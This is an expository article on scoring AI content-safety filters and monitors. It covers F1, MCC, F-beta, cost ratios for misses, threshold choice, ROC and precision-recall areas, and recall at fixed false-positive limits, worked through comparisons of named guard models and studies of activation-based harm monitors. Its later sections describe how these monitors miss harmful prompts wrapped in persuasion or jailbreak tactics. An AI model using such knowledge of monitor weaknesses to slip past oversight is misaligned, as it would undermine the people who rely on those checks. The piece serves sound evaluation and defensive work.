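Filter A misses 500 of the 1,000 harmful messages and raises 500 false alarms, B misses 20 and raises 2,650, and C misses 730 and raises 6. Their costs depend heavily on $k$:

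| Cost of a miss ($k$) | Filter A | Filter B | Filter C | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,670 | 736 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 2,710 | 2,196 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 5,500 | 2,850 | 7,306 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 50,500 | 4,650 | 73,006 | 100,000 |

Choosing B over A avoids 480 misses and adds 2,150 false alarms, so B is better once $k$ exceeds 2,150/480, or about 4.5. C is better than A only when $k$ is below about 2.1. Between those values, A is best.

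F1 ranked A first, which is right only if a miss is as bad as $k$ false alarms, with $k$ between 2.1 and 4.5. MCC ranked A last, below B and C, which tied. No value of $k$ gives that order, because B beats A only when $k$ is above 4.5 and C beats A only when $k$ is below 2.1.

If a developer tosses a coin to decide whether B or C checks each message, the combination will on average miss 375 harmful messages and raise 1,328 false alarms. Both numbers are halfway between those of B and C, so its cost is also halfway between theirs, whatever $k$ is. Its F1 is 0.423, the same as for B and C separately. But its MCC is 0.446, compared with 0.514 for each filter alone, even though mixing them doesn't raise the cost above their average.

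### The threshold with the best F1

Tuning a filter to F1 or MCC implies a value of $k$, even though most developers who do so never choose one. Singh and Khim (2021), in *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy*, consider any score that is computed from the confusion matrix and never falls when a filter corrects an error. They prove that the best classifier under such a score flags items whose probability of harm is above some threshold, though it may need to choose at random for items exactly at the threshold. F1 and MCC are both such scores, so the implied $k$ for each is the value for which $1/(1+k)$ equals its best threshold.

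Correcting a miss raises F1 by more than removing a false alarm does, because it also adds a true positive. So $k$ is not 1 for F1, even though FP and FN have the same coefficient in its formula and *Is $F_1$ Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?* (2024) describes F1 as treating all misclassifications equally.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, worked out where this leaves the threshold. With calibrated probabilities, the threshold that gives the best F1 is half of that best F1. A short way to see this is to write F1 using the number of items flagged and the number that are harmful:

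$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{\text{flagged} + \text{harmful}}$$

$F_1$ is twice the number of harmful items flagged, divided by the number of items flagged plus the fixed number of harmful items. Flagging one more item, with probability $\eta$ of being harmful, adds $2\eta$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. Adding to both parts of a fraction raises it only if the ratio of the two additions is larger than the fraction itself, so the extra flag raises $F_1$ on average only if $2\eta > F_1$, or $\eta > F_1/2$. A developer who flags items in order, starting with the most likely to be harmful, therefore maximizes expected $F_1$ by stopping when the next item's $\eta$ is no longer above half the current $F_1$.

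Setting $F_1/2$ equal to $1/(1+k)$ gives $k = 2/F_1 - 1$:

| Best attainable F1 | Threshold | Implied $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 45% | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 30% | 2.3 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 9 |
| 0.02 | 1% | 99 |

This formula doesn't account for how bad the harm is. A developer would be treating a missed insult as equal to nine false alarms if the insult filter is poor, but a missed weapons request as equal to only 1.2 if the weapons filter is excellent. A filter also becomes less cautious when a developer improves it and tunes it again. If its best F1 rises from 0.2 to 0.9, it will no longer flag messages with a 30% chance of being harmful.

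Whether a message gets flagged can even depend on what other people send. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, an item with a 10% chance of being positive is flagged if it has the highest probability in its batch. In a large batch where every other item has a 50% chance, the best F1 is about 2/3, so the threshold rises to 1/3 and the same item is not flagged.

At the other extreme, an uninformative filter gives every message a probability equal to the prevalence. Its best F1 comes from flagging everything, which at a prevalence of 0.1% implies a $k$ of 1,000. Lipton and colleagues warn that this can go unnoticed in systems with many labels. They studied the tagging of biomedical articles with 26,853 subject terms and found that if a classifier loses the features that predict a rare term, tuning for the average F1 across terms makes it apply that term often. A developer who tunes a separate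 threshold for each of many rare harms could have the same problem.

### The matching rule for MCC

When harmful items are scarce, MCC is close to the geometric mean of precision and recall. Squaring this gives:

$$\text{precision} \times \text{recall} = \frac{TP^2}{\text{flagged} \times \text{harmful}}$$

The harmful total is fixed again, so only $TP^2/\text{flagged}$ matters. One more flag raises $TP^2$ by a proportion of about $2\eta/TP$ and the number flagged by a proportion of $1/\text{flagged}$. The score rises if the first is larger, which means

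$$\eta > \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{TP}{\text{flagged}} = \frac{\text{precision}}{2}$$

The best threshold for MCC is therefore half the precision at that threshold, and the implied $k$ is $2/\text{precision} - 1$. Sumpter (2023), in *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure*, derives the same condition for the product of precision and recall. If true negatives are included, the exact threshold is $\pi + (p-\pi)(1-2q)/(2(1-q))$, where $p$ is precision, $\pi$ is prevalence and $q$ is the share flagged. This is almost exactly $p/2$ when $\pi$ and $q$ are both small.

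In Holzmann and Klar's simulation with 1% positives, the threshold with the highest Matthews correlation had a precision of about 35%, so choosing that threshold means counting one miss as being as bad as about 4.7 false alarms.

The filter from the first section can show how much the choice matters. Suppose its scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for harmful messages and one for harmless ones, spaced so that some threshold gives a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.01. On 1,000,000 messages with 1,000 harmful, three ways of setting the threshold give these results:

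| Threshold chosen for | Flag above | Harmful messages caught | False alarms | F1 | MCC | Implied $k$ | Cost at $k=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best F1 | 31% | 546 | 240 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 2.3 | 45,640 |
| Best MCC | 37% | 514 | 176 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1.7 | 48,776 |
| Lowest cost at $k=100$ | 1% | 878 | 7,299 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 100 | 19,499 |

The thresholds chosen for F1 and MCC are close together, and both let nearly half of the harmful messages through. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, either one causes more than twice as much total harm as the best threshold. Someone who saw only the F1 or MCC column would probably reject that best threshold.

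### Hand and Christen's objection

The statistician David Hand and the computer scientist Peter Christen reached a related complaint by a different route. They were studying record linkage, the task of finding records in databases that refer to the same person or thing. Matching pairs are rare there, so researchers usually report F1. Hand and Christen, in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms*, rewrite F1 as an ordinary weighted average:

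$$F_1 = w \times \text{recall} + (1-w) \times \text{precision}, \qquad w = \frac{\text{harmful}}{\text{harmful} + \text{flagged}}$$

The weight $w$ on recall falls as the filter flags more items. It is 0.50 for filter A, which flags 1,000 messages, 0.22 for B, which flags 3,630, and 0.78 for C, which flags 276. B's excellent recall and C's excellent precision therefore count for little. Hand and Christen argue that the problem and the user should determine the relative importance of precision and recall, and that comparing classifiers with different weights is like comparing one person's height in centimetres with another's in inches.

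They suggest setting each classifier's threshold so that all of them flag the same number of items, which makes F1's weights on precision and recall the same for every classifier. If that number equals the number of truly positive items, each weight is one half. Their tests show that this can change a comparison. On a set of 286,141 pairs of publication records, two methods' curves crossed at about 0.7 in the usual plot of F1 against the similarity threshold, but the crossing had no clear meaning because the same threshold gave the two methods different weights. When they plotted F1 against the weight on recall, one method was best up to a weight of about 0.55, two others were best above that, and the fourth was never best.

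Having every filter flag the same number of items makes sense when reviewers can check only a fixed number a day. It works less well when $k$ is known, because all calibrated filters should then use the same probability threshold, where they will usually flag different numbers. Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023) acknowledge this conflict in *A Review of the F-Measure* and avoid it by replacing F1 with an arithmetic mean of precision and recall with fixed weights.

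Fixed weights have a problem too. A filter that flags only one message, correctly, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.001. With equal weights it scores 0.5005, slightly more than filter A, which catches 500 harmful messages. F1 gives the single-flag filter 0.002. In *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?*, Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2025) make a more general case for F1. They test scores against axioms that a ranking of classifiers should satisfy, and find that F1 and its weighted versions pass, while the arithmetic and geometric means of precision and recall fail.

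Another part of the criticism is that F1 has no plain meaning, since an average of precision and recall is not the probability of anything. Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020) partly answered this themselves with a score called F*:

$$F^* = \frac{F_1}{2-F_1} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

F* is the share of harmful or flagged items that are both. It always ranks filters in the same order as F1, so anyone who objects to F1 only because it is hard to interpret can report F* instead. Sumpter offers another interpretation, that choosing the threshold with the highest F1 roughly maximizes the chance that a random harmful item is flagged and a random flagged item is harmful. In his tests of two classifiers on census and mammogram data, the threshold that maximized this chance gave an F1 within 0.005 of the best possible.

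These replies show that F1 gives a coherent ranking with an understandable meaning, and that the weighted average is only one of several ways to write F1. But however the formula is written, the implied $k$ at the best threshold is exactly $1/F^*$, so it still changes with the quality of the filter.

### Giving recall more weight with F-beta

The usual repair is a more general score, F-beta, which has a parameter $\beta$ for the importance of recall:

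$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,TP}{\beta^2 \times \text{harmful} + \text{flagged}}$$

F1 is the case where $\beta$ is 1. The information scientist C. J. van Rijsbergen, whose 1979 book is the source of the measure, described $\beta$ as how many times as much importance a user attaches to recall as to precision. It is tempting to read this as the cost of a miss, but the two are different. By the same argument as for F1, the best threshold is $F_\beta/(1+\beta^2)$, so the implied $k$ is:

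$$k = \frac{1+\beta^2}{F_\beta} - 1$$

Since $F_\beta$ is at most 1, $k$ is always at least $\beta^2$. How far $k$ exceeds that minimum depends on the quality of the filter. With $\beta = 2$, the threshold weights a miss at least 4 times as heavily as a false alarm, but the actual ratio is 4.6 if the best F2 is 0.9 and 24 if it is 0.2. The bell-curve filter above would need a $\beta$ of about 9 to reach a $k$ of 100, while a perfect filter would need 10. Someone who knows $k$ well enough to work out the right $\beta$ could use the cost directly.

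Piérard and colleagues show that, as positives become rarer, ranking classifiers by F-beta with any fixed $\beta$ ends up the same as ranking them by precision alone. The running filter has a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 1%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a second filter with a recall of 0.30 and a false-positive rate of 0.2% has a higher F1 (0.18 against 0.15). But if each miss counts as much as $k = 100$ false positives, the second filter's weighted error total per million items is 71,998, against 19,990 for the first.

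Favoring precision is sometimes right. If $k$ stays at 100 and prevalence falls to 0.01%, there are so few harmful messages to miss that the second filter has the lower weighted error total, about 9,000 against 11,000. But F1 starts to favor that filter at a higher prevalence than $k = 100$ justifies.

Piérard and colleagues propose choosing $\beta$ so that the ranking falls halfway between those given by precision and recall. On a medical imaging leaderboard with 16 entries, changing $\beta$ produced 44 different rankings, and the halfway point was at $\beta = 0.43$. A halfway ranking may suit a leaderboard whose organizers don't know how anyone will use the entries, but there is no reason to expect it to match the harm that a safety filter's errors do.

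### When k is only known within a range

Few developers can name an exact $k$. Hand and Christen report that doctors find it very difficult to choose this balance even for familiar diseases. Asking people which of two classifiers they prefer can be easier, and *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018) develops this into a method for recovering the weights behind their choices. For example, someone who would rather deploy B than A has a $k$ above 4.5.

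A rough range is often enough to choose a filter. If everyone agrees that a miss is as bad as somewhere between 20 and 500 false alarms, B has the lowest weighted error total of the three filters across that range, so there is no need to agree on an exact number. The number still matters for setting a threshold, which would be 4.8% at 20 false alarms per miss and 0.2% at 500.

If $k$ could be anywhere from 2 to 10, the filter with the lowest loss depends on its value. One option is to compare how far each filter's loss could exceed the lowest. By this test B is the safest choice, because its loss is at most 1,224 above the lowest (when $k$ is 2), compared with 2,650 for A and 4,456 for C (both when $k$ is 10).

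Another option is to average over the range, but the answer can depend on the scale. Averaging evenly over $k$ from 2 to 10 gives the same result as setting $k$ to 6, so B comes out best. Lombardo and colleagues instead average over the weight $k/(1+k)$, which runs from 0.67 to 0.91 for the same range. Averaging evenly over that scale gives more influence to low values of $k$, and A comes out best.

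Christen and colleagues recommend the H-measure when a developer cannot fix a threshold. It averages performance over a distribution of values for how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. The suggested default, for people with no information about this, is centred on the two errors being equally bad. For filters with fixed thresholds, the default gives the same ranking as $k = 1$, which would put C first. A developer who knows that misses are worse should replace the default with a distribution over plausible values.

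Using a single $k$ also treats all misses as equally bad, although a filter may cover both insults and weapons. Lombardo and colleagues simulated costs that varied from item to item and found that a score based on one cost ratio still tracked the total cost well in almost all their scenarios. This supports using a typical $k$ to compare filters. If a filter gives a separate probability for each kind of harm, its developer can also set a separate $k$, and therefore a separate threshold, for each kind.

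## What do scores at a fixed false-positive rate reveal that F1 hides?

F1 and MCC each describe a filter at one threshold. Developers often want a different threshold once they work out how bad a miss is. Two filters with the same F1 at their default settings can behave very differently at other thresholds. Researchers therefore also measure filters across many thresholds, or at the threshold where a filter flags a chosen share of harmless items.

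### Trying every threshold

Suppose a developer sets the threshold so high that the filter flags nothing, then lowers it past one item's score at a time. Recall rises whenever the threshold passes a harmful item, and the false-positive rate rises whenever it passes a harmless one. Plotting recall against the false-positive rate gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and plotting precision against recall gives the precision-recall curve.

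The bell-curve filter from the previous section gives these points:

| False-positive rate | Recall | Precision, half of items harmful | Precision, 0.1% of items harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.975 | 0.951 | 0.019 |
| 1% | 0.900 | 0.989 | 0.083 |
| 0.1% | 0.698 | 0.999 | 0.411 |
| 0.01% | 0.456 | 0.9998 | 0.820 |

The first two columns trace the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on the class mix. The area under it (ROC AUC) is the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one, and for this filter it is 0.995 at either prevalence. Average precision, which approximates the area under the precision-recall curve, is also 0.995 when half the items are harmful, but falls to about 0.64 when one in a thousand is.

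ROC AUC gives very little weight to the thresholds that matter most for rare harms. False-positive rates below 1% cover a hundredth of the plot's width, so they can add at most 0.01 to the area. A filter that scores 1% of harmless items above every harmful item and the other 99% below has a ROC AUC of 0.99, but it can't catch any harmful content until it has flagged that 1%. If one message in a thousand is harmful, its precision never exceeds 0.091.

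Two other measures cover only low false-positive rates. For recall at a fixed false-positive rate, the developer picks a limit such as 5%, finds the lowest threshold at which the filter flags no more than 5% of harmless items, and reports recall at that threshold. Partial AUC is the area under the ROC curve between a false-positive rate of zero and a chosen limit. Dividing it by the limit gives the average recall over that range. With a limit of 10%, this average is 1 for a perfect filter and 0.05 for one that flags at random.

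Recall at a fixed false-positive rate can be disappointing even when ROC AUC is high. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested a monitor for language-model agents that combines the model's internal activations with observable signals. The monitor's ROC AUC was higher on the MUP dataset than on LASR (0.957 versus 0.935), but it caught fewer of the positives at a 5% false-positive rate (64% versus 72%). The researchers had required recall of at least 80% at both 5% and 10% false-positive rates, and the monitor did not meet that requirement on either dataset.

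### Iris Content Guard

In November 2026 the AI company Reflection released Iris Content Guard, a filter for reviewing logged conversations with AI assistants. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) compares the filter with seven open models on Reflection's own test set of 1,479 harmful and 1,716 harmless requests. Iris gives each item a score between 0 and 1 for each of 14 kinds of harm and by default flags it if any score reaches 0.5. Most of the other models write a verdict, several after writing out their reasoning. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "Controversial", which its strict mode counts as harmful and its loose mode as harmless.

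| Requests | F1 | Harmless flagged by default | Caught at 5% limit | Caught at 10% limit | Partial AUC (to 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 88.8% | 11.6% | 78.6% | 88.6% | 0.728 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 8.6% | 46.6% | 87.3% | 0.479 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 11.1% | 51.2% | 80.5% | 0.476 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.1% | 7.7% | 66.1% | 84.4% | 0.598 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 78.4% | 29.3% | 43.2% | 57.9% | 0.372 |
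| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 76.5% | 4.8% | 66.1% | 74.9% | 0.549 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 74.7% | 5.1% | 62.3% | 70.4% | 0.517 |
| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | 73.5% | 17.4% | 40.4% | 55.3% | 0.378 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, loose | 64.0% | 5.9% | 47.1% | 61.9% | 0.435 |

Iris and DeepSeek differ by 0.3 points of F1, but at the 5% false-positive limit Iris catches 78.6% of harmful requests and DeepSeek 46.6%. Their results at the default settings don't show this gap. Calculating recall from F1 and the number of false alarms shows that, by default, DeepSeek caught about 1,291 harmful requests with 148 false alarms, while Iris caught about 1,340 with 199. Iris therefore raised about one extra false alarm for each extra harmful request it caught.

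The 5% limit allows 85 false alarms. To meet it, DeepSeek has to cut at least 63 false alarms, and it then catches 602 fewer harmful requests. Iris has to cut more false alarms, at least 114, but catches only about 178 fewer harmful requests.

Ovalle and colleagues explain this by how they obtained scores from models that write verdicts. They divided the probability the model gave to the "violating" verdict by the total probability of both verdicts. For reasoning models these scores cluster near 0 or 1, probably because the written reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model gives its verdict. A harmful request and a harmless one that the model wrongly flags may then both score above 0.999, so raising the threshold discards both kinds almost indiscriminately.

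A rough check suggests that DeepSeek's scores don't help in choosing which flags to drop. Keeping a random 57% of its default flags would leave about 85 false alarms and about 741 harmful requests, while the threshold on its verdict probabilities kept 689 harmful requests. Part of the shortfall may come from tied scores. The researchers kept these together, so DeepSeek may not have used its whole allowance of false alarms.

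The amount of reasoning also seems to matter, but its effect varies by model. At the 5% false-positive limit, DeepSeek caught 55.1% of harmful requests when it ran at half the reasoning effort, and Qwen3.8-27B rose from 66.1% to 70.6% at low effort. Those results fit the explanation, but GLM-5.3-Flash fell from 51.2% to 41.2% with less reasoning.

The results on the assistants' responses, of which 1,040 were harmful and 3,298 harmless, show the same problem in a different order:

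| Responses | F1 | Harmless flagged by default | Caught at 5% limit | Caught at 10% limit | Partial AUC (to 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 89.0% | 5.8% | 93.2% | 97.5% | 0.879 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 81.3% | 11.0% | 48.3% | 87.0% | 0.474 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 80.3% | 12.8% | 31.0% | 78.6% | 0.342 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.6% | 12.2% | 39.5% | 76.2% | 0.392 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 73.9% | 6.4% | 66.3% | 78.1% | 0.624 |
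| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | 71.0% | 4.5% | 65.7% | 76.3% | 0.591 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 67.9% | 10.1% | 35.4% | 67.4% | 0.348 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 64.7% | 8.6% | 31.0% | 63.7% | 0.339 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, loose | 64.1% | 1.7% | 64.9% | 77.0% | 0.609 |

The three general-purpose models (GLM, DeepSeek and Qwen3.8) rank right after Iris by F1. At the 5% false-positive limit, Shieldstral and both modes of Qwen3Guard beat all three, although their F1 scores are 5 to 17 points lower.

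These tables also show how much the results depend on the false-positive limit. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B flags 4.8% of harmless requests by default, so a 5% limit doesn't reduce its recall on requests. On responses it flags 10.1% by default, and the same limit cuts its recall from about 68% to 35%. DeepSeek is only 1.3 points behind Iris on requests if the limit is 10%. A team that can accept DeepSeek's 8.6% false-positive rate has no reason to care about its collapse at 5%. Reading only the 5% column therefore gives a misleading picture of DeepSeek, as does reading only F1.

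The size of Iris's lead is less certain than the general point about scores. Reflection built both the filter and the test, and part of the filter's training data came from internal prompts. On ten public benchmarks with their original labels, Shieldstral had a higher average F1 than Iris on both requests (0.819 against 0.816) and responses (0.853 against 0.820). Iris moved ahead after the researchers removed items whose labels conflicted with Reflection's policy. They reported only F1 on these benchmarks, so it is unclear whether the gap at a 5% false-positive rate would appear elsewhere. Choosing each threshold on the same items used for scoring could have inflated every model's results, but when the researchers chose thresholds on one part of the data and scored another, no model's recall at the 5% limit changed by more than 1.2 points.

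Overall recall at a false-positive limit is still an average over kinds of harm. At the threshold where Iris catches 78.6% of harmful requests, it catches 88.3% of those about coercive control but only 61.1% of those about chemical weapons. Three of the other models catch 65.6% of the chemical weapons requests. If missing a weapons request is the worst error the filter can make, Iris's lower recall on them may matter more than its overall lead.

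### What a 5% limit means on real traffic

Nearly half of the requests in Reflection's test are harmful. Suppose instead that one request in a thousand is, and that Iris keeps its recall of 78.6% at a 5% false-positive rate. By the base-rate formula, its precision is then:

$$\frac{0.786 \times 0.001}{0.786 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} = 0.015$$

Out of a million requests, Iris would catch 786 of the 1,000 harmful ones and flag 49,950 harmless ones, or about 64 false alarms for each catch. DeepSeek would catch 320 fewer harmful requests with the same number of false alarms, for a precision of 0.9%. If either filter were used to block users at that setting, almost every block would be a mistake.

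A 5% limit may still suit a first stage that passes its flags to a slower, more accurate classifier. Harmful requests are fifteen times as common among the flags as in the traffic, and the second classifier reads only a twentieth of the traffic. The limit could also suit a team that reviews a small set of logs, which is the use Reflection describes. Ovalle and colleagues advise such teams to choose a threshold on a labeled sample of their own conversations, because false-positive rates there may differ from those in the test.

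For half of its flags to be correct at the same recall, Iris would need a false-positive rate of about 0.08%. That is about one false alarm among the test's 1,716 harmless requests, so the test is far too small to show what recall would be at that rate. Iris's partial AUC gives an average recall of 72.8% over false-positive rates from 0 to 10%. Between 5% and 10%, its recall must be between 78.6% and 88.6%, so its average recall below 5% must be between 57% and 67%. Recall will be lower still at the lowest false-positive rates, where a filter for rare harms would have to operate.

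### Two guards with nearly the same F1

False alarms can differ a great deal between filters even without any change to their thresholds. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, describe two safety guards, Polyglot-DC1 and Polyglot-DC2. They compared these with four public guards on standard safety benchmarks and on two sets of hard negatives (harmless items that resemble harmful ones), PHTest and OR-Bench hard-1k.

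| Guard | F1, English prompts | PHTest prompts flagged | OR-Bench hard-1k prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | 89.9 | 23.8% | 82.2% |
| Polyglot-DC2 | 88.9 | 9.8% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 88.1 | 29.2% | 72.7% |
| Polyglot-DC1 | 88.0 | 20.0% | 14.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 86.3 | 17.8% | 90.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 75.8 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B scores one F1 point higher than Polyglot-DC2, but it flags more than twice as many harmless prompts on PHTest and eleven times as many on OR-Bench. Llama Guard 4 has by far the lowest F1 but is among the least likely to flag harmless prompts.

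F1 on ordinary benchmarks changes little when false alarms increase. When half the items are harmful, F1 equals $2r/(1+r+f)$, where $r$ is recall and $f$ is the false-positive rate. With recall at 0.90, doubling $f$ from 5% to 10% lowers F1 only from 0.923 to 0.900, and about four points of extra recall would make up the loss. On traffic where one message in a thousand is harmful, the same doubling cuts precision in half.

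Two details complicate the comparison in the table. The F1 scores and the false-alarm rates come from different items, so the harmless prompts that separate the guards were not used to calculate F1. For guards that have a "Controversial" label, Manohararajah and Thangarasa also counted the label as harmful on some benchmarks and harmless on others, whichever gave the higher F1. A guard in use needs one fixed rule, so its F1 would be no higher than the one in the table, and probably lower.

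The guards also rank differently on the two sets of harmless prompts. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b flags slightly fewer prompts than Polyglot-DC1 on PHTest, but six times as many on OR-Bench. These rates are high because the prompts were selected to be difficult, so they are a poor guide to ordinary use, where Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of traffic.

### Which harmless items?

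A filter's false-positive rate depends on which harmless items it is tested on, and it can vary even among sets that were not designed to be difficult. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tested a safety moderator on seven harmless benchmarks. The version built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model flagged nothing in a set of school maths problems or a set of coding tasks, but it flagged 5.3% of Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. Its average over the seven was 1.2%. The same moderator could therefore pass or fail a 5% limit depending on which benchmark its developer used.

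Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) show how this can reverse a conclusion in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. Across 15 language models, they studied monitors that read a model's internal activations to detect harmful requests. Such a monitor is useful only if it catches harmful requests that the model would have answered, so they compared each monitor with the model's own refusals, treating a refusal as a flag. Their reworded test prompts included harmful requests wrapped in a persuasive argument and harmless instructions with violent-sounding words, such as "Create a 3-step plan to assassinate procrastination."

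They first set each threshold on plain harmless prompts, so that the monitor flagged about as many of them as the model refused, typically 1%. At this setting, one monitor, a linear classifier trained on 4,000 labeled examples, flagged 72% of the persuasive harmful prompts that the models had answered and 79% of those disguised with jailbreak tactics. But it also flagged 35% of the reworded harmless prompts, while the models refused only 4.5% of them. Llama Guard 3, a separately trained safety classifier, flagged 37% of these prompts.

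They then changed the threshold so that the monitor flagged only as many reworded harmless prompts as the models refused. At this threshold, the monitor caught 31.5% of all the harmful prompts, while the models refused 32.1%. The monitor was therefore no better than the refusals, although it had earlier seemed to catch most of the harmful prompts that the models missed.

The result changed once more when the researchers used only one kind of harmless prompt to set the threshold:

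| Harmless prompts used to set the threshold | Harmful prompts caught, compared with the model's refusals |
|---|---|
| All reworded harmless prompts | 2 points fewer |
| Harmless requests in jailbreak-style wrapping | 8 points fewer |
| Harmless requests with alarming words | 47 points more |

The 47-point gain is misleading. The monitor's training data included many harmless requests that sound alarming, so it rarely scored such requests highly, which allowed a low threshold. At that threshold it flagged 59% of the harmless requests in jailbreak-style wrapping, against 4% for the refusals. Mishra and colleagues note that only about 24 flagged harmless prompts per model determine the main threshold, so small differences between monitors may be noise, but a 55-point swing between two sets of harmless prompts is too large to be noise.

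To estimate how many users a filter will interrupt, a developer needs harmless items drawn at random from the traffic. Hard negatives, which are harmless requests that sound harmful, test whether the filter has learned to tell such requests from harmful ones. A false-positive rate measured on one kind of set can't be used as an estimate of the rate on the other.

### One number for the whole curve

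Many papers report a single area under the whole curve instead of choosing a false-positive limit. Researchers disagree about which area to use, or whether to use one at all, and much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about thresholds and prevalence.

Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, object that ROC AUC contains no information about precision. In one of their examples, a classifier trained on hepatitis C records had a seemingly respectable ROC AUC of 0.781, but its precision was almost zero and its MCC was 0.135. They also simulated about 70,000 classification tasks and found that MCC ranged from about 0.2 to 1 when ROC AUC was close to 1.

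They are right that ROC AUC can hide terrible precision. But they computed MCC at a fixed threshold of 0.5 and compared it with an area that covers all thresholds, so a low MCC beside a high ROC AUC may only mean that 0.5 was a poor threshold. The bell-curve filter has a ROC AUC of 0.995, but its MCC on rare harms is 0.62 if its developer chose the threshold to maximize MCC and 0.31 if the developer chose it by treating a miss as being as bad as 100 false alarms. Their simulations also went no lower than a prevalence of 5%, and on live traffic a low MCC may mostly reflect how rare harm is.

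*The MCC-F1 curve* (Cao, Chicco and Hoffman, 2020) plots F1 against MCC, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, at every threshold instead of a single fixed one. It recommends the threshold whose point lies closest to the corner where both scores are perfect. For rare harms this adds little, because both scores then depend almost entirely on precision and recall, and the recommended threshold still implies a weight for misses relative to false alarms that nobody chose. The paper also criticizes partial ROC curves for leaving out part of the data. That objection seems weak for a safety filter, because the part left out is where the filter would flag an unacceptable share of harmless messages.

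*Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (Li, 2024) reaches the opposite conclusion from Chicco and Jurman. Li took records of 6,214 people arrested in Florida, 45% of whom reoffended, and made 155 versions with prevalence from about 8% to 83% by adding cases of one class and dropping cases of the other. For each version, Li trained five kinds of model and ranked them, together with random guessing, by different measures. ROC AUC gave the most stable rankings. The variance in a trained model's rank was 0.11 to 0.42 under ROC AUC, 0.59 to 1.25 under MCC, and 1.26 to 2.21 under F1.

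Li treats this stability as a virtue because precision depends on the data as well as the model. That makes sense for comparing models without knowing where they will be used. It is less helpful to a developer who knows that harm is rare and needs to predict the number of false alarms, because a measure that never changes with prevalence doesn't provide that number. Li's comparison also used a fixed threshold of 0.5 for every measure except ROC AUC. As positives became scarce, the retrained models flagged fewer items until recall was almost zero, so some of the instability of F1 and MCC came from leaving the threshold unadjusted.

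The area under the precision-recall curve is the usual recommendation for rare classes. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the reason people give for it. They set the threshold at the score of each harmful item in turn and write both areas as averages over those thresholds, where $f$ is the false-positive rate, $q$ is the share of all items flagged and $\pi$ is prevalence:

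$$\text{ROC AUC} = 1 - \text{average of } f \qquad\qquad \text{PR AUC} = 1 - (1-\pi) \times \text{average of } \frac{f}{q}$$

The only difference that depends on the filter is the division by $q$. Because $q$ is tiny near the top of the ranking, an error there lowers the precision-recall area far more than an error further down. Suppose 1,000 of a million messages are harmful, and the highest-scoring message is harmless while the second is harmful. Swapping those two raises average precision by 0.0005. The 900th harmful message has 9,990 harmless ones above it, and swapping it with the harmless one directly above raises average precision by less than 0.00000001. The first swap raises average precision about 66,000 times as much as the second, but both raise ROC AUC by the same amount.

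McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure should depend on which errors matter in use, whatever the prevalence. If false alarms matter most, the measure should give more weight to the top of the ranking. If misses matter most, it should give more weight to harmful items with low scores. If nobody knows how the filter will be used, all errors should count equally, as they do in ROC AUC. They also warn about data that mix groups with different prevalence. In simulations with one group at 5% and another at 1%, repeatedly fixing whichever error most improved the precision-recall area mainly helped the 5% group. On four real datasets, results were mixed when the groups had similar prevalence, but the higher-prevalence group again benefited more when the difference was larger. A filter tuned this way could, for example, improve mostly in the languages where abuse is common.

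Their argument corrects a real mistake, since rarity alone doesn't decide which errors matter. But rarity does help decide where a filter should operate. If a miss is as bad as $k$ false alarms, lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as the harm it prevents, $k\pi$ times the gain in recall, exceeds the harm it adds, $1-\pi$ times the rise in the false-positive rate. The best threshold is therefore where the slope of the ROC curve equals

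$$\frac{1-\pi}{k\pi}$$

On a balanced test with both errors equally bad, the slope is 1. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it is also 1 if a miss is as bad as 999 false alarms, so the developer of a filter for rare harms would then use the same threshold as on the balanced test. With $k$ at 100, the slope is about 10. For the bell-curve filter at this prevalence, the best false-positive rate is 0.01% when $k$ is 1, 0.7% when $k$ is 100 and 3.6% when $k$ is 999. False-positive rates above 3.6%, which span more than 96% of the width of the ROC curve, are too high for any $k$ below 999.

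## What does resampling the scarce class change?

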